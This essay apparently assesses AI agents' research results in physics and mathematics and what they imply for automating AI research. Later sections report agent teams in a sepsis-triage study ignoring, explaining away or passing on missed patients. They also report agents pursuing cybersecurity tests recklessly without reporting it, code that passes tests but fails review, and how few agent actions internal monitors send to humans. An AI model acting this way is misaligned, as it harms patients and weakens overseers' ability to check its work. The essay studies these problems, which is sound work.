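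A surprisingly short argument, which Simeon Hellerman published in 2009 in a more careful form, gives an upper limit. Add up e^(−βE) over all the states, where β is one divided by the temperature, and call the total Z(β). Because space and time can swap roles in such a theory, Z(β) = Z(4π²/β). The two sides meet at β = 2π. Comparing how they change near that point gives two conditions, in which y stands for 2πE:

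Σ y e^(−y) = 0 and Σ (y³ − 3y²) e^(−y) = 0

Write y₀ for the lowest state's value of y, which is −πc/6. Adding y₀(3 − y₀) times the first condition to the second gives

Σ y (y − y₀)(y − 3 + y₀) e^(−y) = 0

The lowest state contributes nothing to this sum, because its y − y₀ is zero. If every other state had a y greater than 3 − y₀, the remaining terms would all be positive and could not add up to zero. At least one other state must therefore have a y of at most 3 − y₀. This means the energy gap is at most c/6 + 3/(2π), or about c/6 + 0.48, which is about 20.5 for c = 120.

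(The full argument first removes states that are only ripples on top of others, since otherwise one of those could fill the gap. This barely changes the limit.)

Comparing the two sides of Z(β) = Z(4π²/β) in more detail gives more conditions, which lower the limit. Physicists had used computers to lower it from about c/6 to about c/9 for large c. They would like to reach c/12, where black holes begin, but the simplest version of the method, which uses only this one symmetry and ignores how states spin, cannot get that far. Claude's result gives the exact value of the lowest limit this version can reach.

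Finding the exact answer seems closer to discovery than the 2003 calculation was, because someone can know how to improve an estimate step by step without knowing the exact value it approaches. Researchers can also test an exact answer against the earlier numerical ones.

The agents' independence is harder to judge here than in the nine-loop case. Dobler (2026), in *Claude löst zwei offene Probleme zu Schwarzen Löchern*, refers to agents in the plural, so more than one did the work. The preprint on the phase transition names the system only as an internal Claude research model, whereas Anthropic credits Fable 5.2. Both can be true if the agents ran on an early version of Fable 5.2, as they did in the November formalization. To repeat the work, a physicist needs to know which model did it, what it started with and who chose the approach. The result is much stronger evidence of insight than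 anything in the nine-loop run if the agents found the route to the exact limit themselves, but it shows a capable assistant if experts proposed that route.

### A new theorem with little more than encouragement

The best-documented case of Claude finding something new by itself is in mathematics. Around the start of the August run, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture states that all the zeros that matter for the distribution of prime numbers lie on one vertical line. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the share of these zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

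Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of scripts and reviewed one another's work. Anthropic reports that Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

The new bound combines several earlier lines of work, including a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Part of the argument resembles a fact about lists of numbers. If the numbers add up to S and their squares add up to Q, at least S²/Q of them are nonzero. For example, if ten numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five are nonzero. Claude applied an inequality of this type to a much larger object, in which zeros on the line and zeros off it contribute with opposite signs. Anthropic's mathematicians thought the decision to treat both kinds of zero together,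 in full generality, was what made the result possible.

No one had told Claude how to do this. It had to choose which papers to combine and recognize that the combination was useful. It also downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already found the result. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the proof, and the outside experts Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston examined the paper. Claude and another Anthropic employee produced a Lean version of the proof, which passed comparator, the tool that Anthropic and Buzzard also used to check the Fermat proof.

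Sumner's encouragement may have mattered more than it appears to. Claude doubted at first that it could make progress, and after 650 failures a person had to tell it to go on. A timer could send such messages, like the 19 automatic reminders in the November run, but somebody still has to decide when an effort is worth continuing, because on most open problems another day of work produces nothing.

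The goal was also flexible. An agent that can return any interesting theorem it finds along the way has more chances to succeed than one that must prove a particular statement, as the August team had to.

Anthropic has published detailed transcripts of Claude's work on the zeros, so outsiders can check what Sumner wrote and when. They can't do the same for the Fermat run, because Anthropic has released only selected excerpts.

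### Insight with an expert in charge

People played a much larger part in a result about jamming from mid-2026. Jamming occurs when particles, such as grains of sand in a jar, lock together and become rigid. Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Francesco Zamponi, another specialist, had an open problem in its theory. Claude's first proof contained errors, but its approach was good and led the two physicists to the solution.

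That proof would have failed in Lean. Parisi and Zamponi saw that the idea was worth more than the details, and repairing the proof required people who knew the subject well. Without them, Claude would have delivered a wrong proof. The case is good evidence that Claude can have a useful idea on a hard problem, but it doesn't provide any that Claude can work reliably without supervision.

Experts can also be needed to decide which results are worth having. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes letting Claude use BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, to look for problems that suit Claude. Many sciences use similar calculations, and Claude turned up links to more than a dozen of them, including population genetics and ecology. The links were often sound, but at first they were "scientifically unremarkable". Schwartz, a physicist, then worked with specialists to steer the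 project toward questions that people in those fields care about. The nine-loop run needed no such guidance because von Hippel had already said which answer would impress him.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November went much further than Claude's result on the zeros, but this time a mathematician presented the work with Claude. He was Alpöge, who had helped to check the August theorem (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). The proof is a discovery rather than a formalization, because there was no earlier proof to translate. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities have verified it, and treats how much Alpöge mattered as a separate question. Claude has since helped to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI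 #196*). The proof shows that people and AI can solve the most famous open problems together. It is less useful for measuring what Claude can do alone, since an expert of Alpöge's standing can contribute a great deal in a few sentences.

### Comparison with the August run

The nine-loop calculation and the theorem about zeros are the two results that can be compared most directly with the August run.

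| | Fermat, August | Nine loops | Zeros on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Eleven days | Several days | A day and a half for the successful attempt |
| Output tokens | 6 billion | At most about 80 million, judging by the cost | 31 million, including the failed attempt |
| Steering | Occasional instructions from a researcher | A one-sentence problem, then requests for progress reports | Encouragement from a non-mathematician |
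| Known beforehand | The theorem and its proof | The method | Related theorems, but no route to the new bound |
| Check | Lean | Two routes that agree, and Dixon | Lean and four mathematicians |

The August run was by far the largest. The work on the zeros used about half a million output tokens per subagent, which would fit in a million-token context window. It succeeded through many fairly short attempts and one good combination of ideas, so it is weak evidence about working over long periods. The nine-loop run lasted longer and depended more on keeping each step consistent with earlier ones. It is the clearest example among these results of sustained independent work on a problem whose answer nobody knew.

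The length of a run is a poor guide to how much discovery it involved. Among these three results, the ones that took more tokens were less original. The August agents rewrote an existing proof, and most of their six billion tokens went into details that mathematicians already knew how to supply or could find in the literature. Claude's nine-loop answer was new but came from a known method. The theorem about zeros took the fewest tokens and was the most original.

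Dixon makes a similar distinction. He considers it a great success that language models can carry out complicated recipes that people have written, but thinks the deeper change will come when they propose new principles of physics before people do. The theorem about zeros and the Riemann proof show that AI can already contribute new ideas in mathematics, where a proof can be checked completely. In physics, a new principle would also have to agree with experiments, which none of these results had to do.

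We still don't know how often Claude would succeed on a problem like the nine-loop amplitude. Testing this with ten attempts by one route would cost $10,000 to $20,000 at public prices, much less than repeating the Fermat run once. The nine-loop answer is now public, so a fair test would need another amplitude that specialists had calculated but not released. If Claude found it in eight of the ten attempts from a one-sentence prompt, physicists could plan their work around that success rate. If it succeeded only once, they would need a way to pick out the correct answer from the ten, and would probably have to rely on someone like Dixon for that.

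## What does the run say about AI automating research?

The August run shows that agents can take over a great deal of research work when the goal is fixed and a program can check the results. Much of the interest in automating research is about AI research, because better AI systems could help build their successors. Some AI research closely resembles formalization, but much of it doesn't.

### The parts of a research project

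A research project involves choosing a question, planning how to answer it, carrying out the plan, checking the results and judging what they are worth. Suppose a team at an AI company wonders whether a model would learn to program better if it saw easy problems before hard ones. Somebody has to think of this question and choose it over others. The team then decides which models to train and compare, writes the code, runs the training and checks that any improvement isn't due to luck or a bug. Somebody then has to decide whether a gain of half a percentage point justifies changing how the company trains its main model.

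The August agents carried out the whole formalization and, using Lean, did most of the checking. They also did a lot of planning, although they knew from the published proof which major results they needed. People chose the question, and nobody had to judge whether the answer was worth having, because mathematicians had cared about the theorem for more than three centuries.

People and Claude divide everyday programming in much the same way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well.

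Some evidence suggests that Claude is getting better at planning. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. However, a person had already chosen the project in which these decisions arose, so they are closer to deciding how to prove a card than to choosing Fermat's Last Theorem as the project.

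Judging what an idea is worth seems to be harder. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2, its report on testing the model, also covers Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. It describes the exercise in which expert teams wrote research reports with the model's help. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, the model overestimated the novelty of slight variations on existing ideas. One researcher may lose a few weeks to this mistake, but a thousand agents could use up a company's computing capacity on ideas that aren't worth testing.

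### Why the result could carry over

AI research is largely writing software and running experiments with it, and programs can test much of both. Suppose a company wants its training code to run faster without changing the results. An agent can rewrite a function, run the old and new versions on the same data, compare the outputs and measure the time. If the outputs differ, the agent tries again. Other agents can work on other functions at the same time. This task has most of what made the August run possible, including a fixed goal and a test that is easy to run.

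Agents have also become good at reproducing published results. In a benchmark called CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

A team of agents can even divide up a task without being assigned parts. In one multi-agent test that Anthropic published during the August run, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. All the agents got the same prompt, and each had its own virtual machine. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned section of code,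 found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

The team of agents found nearly thirteen times as many flaws as the separate agents and used about four times as many tokens. But about half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the core code, the two methods found roughly the same number of flaws per token. The team did better mainly because its agents could choose where to search, and some built tools or specialized in one type of flaw. Choosing where to search is a modest form of choosing a research question, but people had still picked the 15 projects and defined what counted as a discovery.

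AI progress in general has also been fastest where results are easy to check. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly concern programming and mathematics. It found no such change on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their recent training on this kind of setting, but also says there is too little older data to rule out an acceleration.

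In August, the limit of five attempts would have left about 5,000 of the 29,511 theorems unproved, assuming the 30% success rate per attempt from the earlier example. An AI company can give its own agents far more than five attempts, as long as each attempt is cheap.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

The most direct evidence about AI research comes from AI companies' own work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring how much of this work AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

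IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its model development work. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and listed about 15,000 tasks. It arranged them in a tree with 542 entries, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated each kind was.

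The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. The August formalization would fit level 4 quite well. Claude did not reach level 5 on any of the work that Anthropic measured, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

The share of tasks led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A task counts as led by Claude only when its rating crosses a threshold, so this rise doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as capable. If people still made the final decisions on many tasks in February, a moderate improvement in the model could have moved many of them over the threshold at once. For the same reason, progress over the next six months could look either very fast or very slow.

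The ratings may also be too generous or too strict, because Claude both collected the evidence and judged it. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. They could rate a few hundred of the tasks and compare their ratings with Claude's.

Claude's share of the code is higher still. The Next Web's headline put it at 80%, and The Decoder reported over 90%. Coding is the part of AI research most like the August run, since Claude can test what it writes immediately. The share measures how much of the coding people have handed over, not how much faster the research goes.

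Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's total output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and each project needs a fixed amount of both. Even if coding now took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects and write only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that the rest of the work has become faster too or that each project now uses more code. A commenter on Kwa's post describes something like the second case, saying their team can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones "about as often as before". If Anthropic's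 researchers are in the same position, most of the extra code is poor evidence of how fast they make discoveries.

### What changes without a cheap, exact checker

A program that passes its tests can still be bad. METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. Today's models are much stronger, so the gap may be smaller now. The August proof still had a similar weakness. Lean accepted it, but it was full of copied lemmas and slow files.

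Another problem with experiments in AI research is that chance affects their results. Suppose agents test 1,000 changes to a training method, and only ten of them help. If 90% of the useful changes and 5% of the useless ones pass the test, nine useful changes and about 50 useless ones will pass, so about five in six of the changes that pass will be useless.

Repeating the test helps a lot if the errors are independent. A second test of the changes that passed would leave about eight useful ones and two or three useless ones. A third test would leave about seven useful ones and almost certainly no useless ones. The three rounds take about 1,070 tests in total, so a noisy check can sometimes do nearly as well as an exact one.

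Repeating a test doesn't help when the test itself is misleading. If some test questions have leaked into the training data, a model will get an inflated score every time. Similarly, a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, however often researchers confirm it on the small one. Lean avoids this problem because a proof it accepts holds in every case the theorem covers.

The cost of each attempt matters as much as its accuracy. In the August proof, Lean needed on average at most about 70 seconds of one processor core's time to compile a theorem. If an AI chip costs $2 an hour, the 98,000 attempts that agents need in the earlier calculation would cost $196,000 if each took one chip for an hour, and nearly $38 million if each took eight chips for a day. For questions about a company's largest models, even ten attempts may be too expensive.

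Experiments also take time that extra agents can't always save. If an experiment takes a day and its result determines the next one, thirty in a row take a month. A company can shorten this by running the next experiment for each possible result before it knows which result is right. With two possible results each time, it could do three steps in a day by running seven experiments instead of three, but ten steps in a day would need 1,023. The August agents could work ahead with much less extra work, because they could use a statement before anyone had proved it and lost work only if it later turned out to be false.

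The time people have to check agents' work is also limited. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. An automatic monitor examined them beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those go to a person. This may be enough to find obviously dangerous actions, but a company can't judge the quality of its agents' research from 50 transcripts a week. That takes expert scoring of the kind METR's staff did by hand for the evaluation designs.

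### How teams of agents fail together

Adding agents can also create problems that a single agent doesn't have. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had records of 400 patients to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, 28 of whom had sepsis.

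The agents had to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. No program could meet both goals, because catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient. With an average of $1,000, even a perfect program could treat only 14 patients and would miss half the cases. The researchers wanted to know whether teams would make the same compromise as a single agent.

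Each team had a manager, who divided the program into eight parts, and eight coders, who couldn't talk to one another. With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught on average 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than single agents' programs did, which means they missed 16 to 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. A program that misses more cases also costs less to use, so the teams had chosen a different and more dangerous balance between cost and missed cases.

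Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they saw that it was missing patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

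That is good evidence for the explanation, but it may be a little too neat, because the Claude model that labeled the agents' behavior was given each run's final result beforehand. It had to support each label with a quotation, but a bad result could still have affected which behavior it labeled.

The researchers then tried several remedies:

| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
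| A group chat for all nine agents | Some improvement with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 |
| Other agents review each part, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole | No reliable improvement |
| Every coder is responsible for safety, or has to report problems to the manager | No reliable improvement |
| The manager writes a document setting out the safety requirements | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
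| One coder is the safety lead and may change any file | Clear improvement with three models, uneven with two |
| Safety document and safety lead together | Reliably as safe as single agents |

The document and the lead seem to work in different ways. A lead made the team members more likely to test the program and fix the problems they found. The document had little effect on testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own parts.

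The results varied on other tasks. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference there. The document and the lead together brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of a single agent. On a third task, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams scored clearly worse on ethics than single agents, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above those of single agents. So a company can't learn how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on another task.

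The same failure could happen in AI research. Suppose eight agents each write part of a training program, and a mistake in how two parts fit together lets the test questions into the training data. Every part passes its own tests, and the model gets an excellent score. Someone has to look at the whole experiment and ask why the score is so high. The August agents needed such a person less, because a false or missing lemma anywhere would have kept them from proving the final theorem.

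Anthropic found different problems in its own tests, which gave teams of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, Opus 4.6 opened 980 requests to merge code and completed only a small share of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because their agents hardly worked on one another's files. Only Sonnet 5's agents did well at both merging code and working on one another's files.

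All the games were bad. They didn't run at a speed suited to people, and their interfaces were baffling. Assigning the agents roles, or making one of them the CEO, made little difference. The safety lead had succeeded, but in a different kind of job. It had a specific result to check and could fix whatever stood in its way, whereas the CEO mainly handed out work, and nobody had given the agents a test for whether a game was fun.

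Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. When Anthropic asked a team of agents to create something impressive, more than half chose one of two projects, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another. A company with 1,000 such AI researchers might explore far fewer than 1,000 directions. The researchers could also get in one another's way when sharing a limited number of chips. In one run of a test with a shared job queue, agents made 2.4 million requests to use the system, and it accepted 117.

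Groups of agents can also ignore information that only one member has. Anthropic gave four agents facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favored the wrong choice, but each agent also had information of its own that pointed to the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. In August, an agent that disagreed with the others could settle the matter with a counterexample, but an agent with an odd experimental result has to persuade its colleagues that the result matters.

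Agents have also pursued tasks recklessly in cybersecurity tests. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes a lack of evidence that any agent in one group that did so tried to report or stop the behavior.

### The dispute over Fable 5.2

Anthropic has to decide whether each new model could speed up AI research enough to need stronger precautions. It calls this danger Autonomy Threat Model 2, and the Fable 5.2 system card concludes that the model doesn't trigger it. Mowshowitz strongly objects to this conclusion, under a heading that accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers. He accepts the card's decision on biological risks and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low.

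His main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared four days before the model's release. METR had access to internal data, staff and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated AI research at Anthropic was moving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and possibly three times as fast. Anthropic had said in its August risk report that AI made research significantly faster but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

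The estimate is less of a contradiction than it first appears. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025 and attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The estimate also covers progress on well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest. METR found that AI mostly helped researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although the researchers saw "signs of life". This fits Anthropic's finding that Claude did not reach level 5 on any of the work Anthropic measured.

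Mowshowitz still has a good case. Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in 2024 and 2025, so a comparison with no AI would give a figure above 1.7. If the true speedup is threefold, AI would account for a factor of about 2.6. A doubling is well within the range METR considers plausible, and a faster pace can be dangerous even if people remain in charge of the research. METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

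Anthropic's conclusion is therefore easier to defend as a claim about independence than about speed. The public can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations remain very uncertain.

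The August run doesn't resolve the dispute either. It shows that agents can do work that would take people years, but not how often AI research needs such work. Agents like these could greatly speed up research at an AI company that has years of well-defined programming to do, but they would help much less at one held back mainly by a lack of good ideas or computing power.

### Research most and least like the August run

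The tasks most like the formalization are large jobs with an exact description of success. One example is translating a company's training software into another programming language, if the old version can be used to test the new one. Others are making the software faster without changing its output, rerunning the experiments in published papers, and finding security flaws that an agent can demonstrate with a working attack. In each case, many agents can work at once and a failed attempt does little harm.

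Improving a training method on small models resembles the formalization less closely. Agents can run and score the experiments, but people need to check that the test measures the right thing and that the gains hold on larger models. A team doing this work would also need an agent or a person responsible for the whole result, with the authority to change any part of it.

The tasks least like the August run are those where a mistake may stay hidden or take months to appear. One is choosing which idea to use in a company's next very large training run, since the company can't afford to try all the alternatives. Another is designing an evaluation for a trait that nobody yet knows how to measure. An especially hard one for safety researchers is predicting whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so after it becomes more capable. An agent could write a convincing argument that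 it will, but researchers would have no program that could check whether the argument is right.
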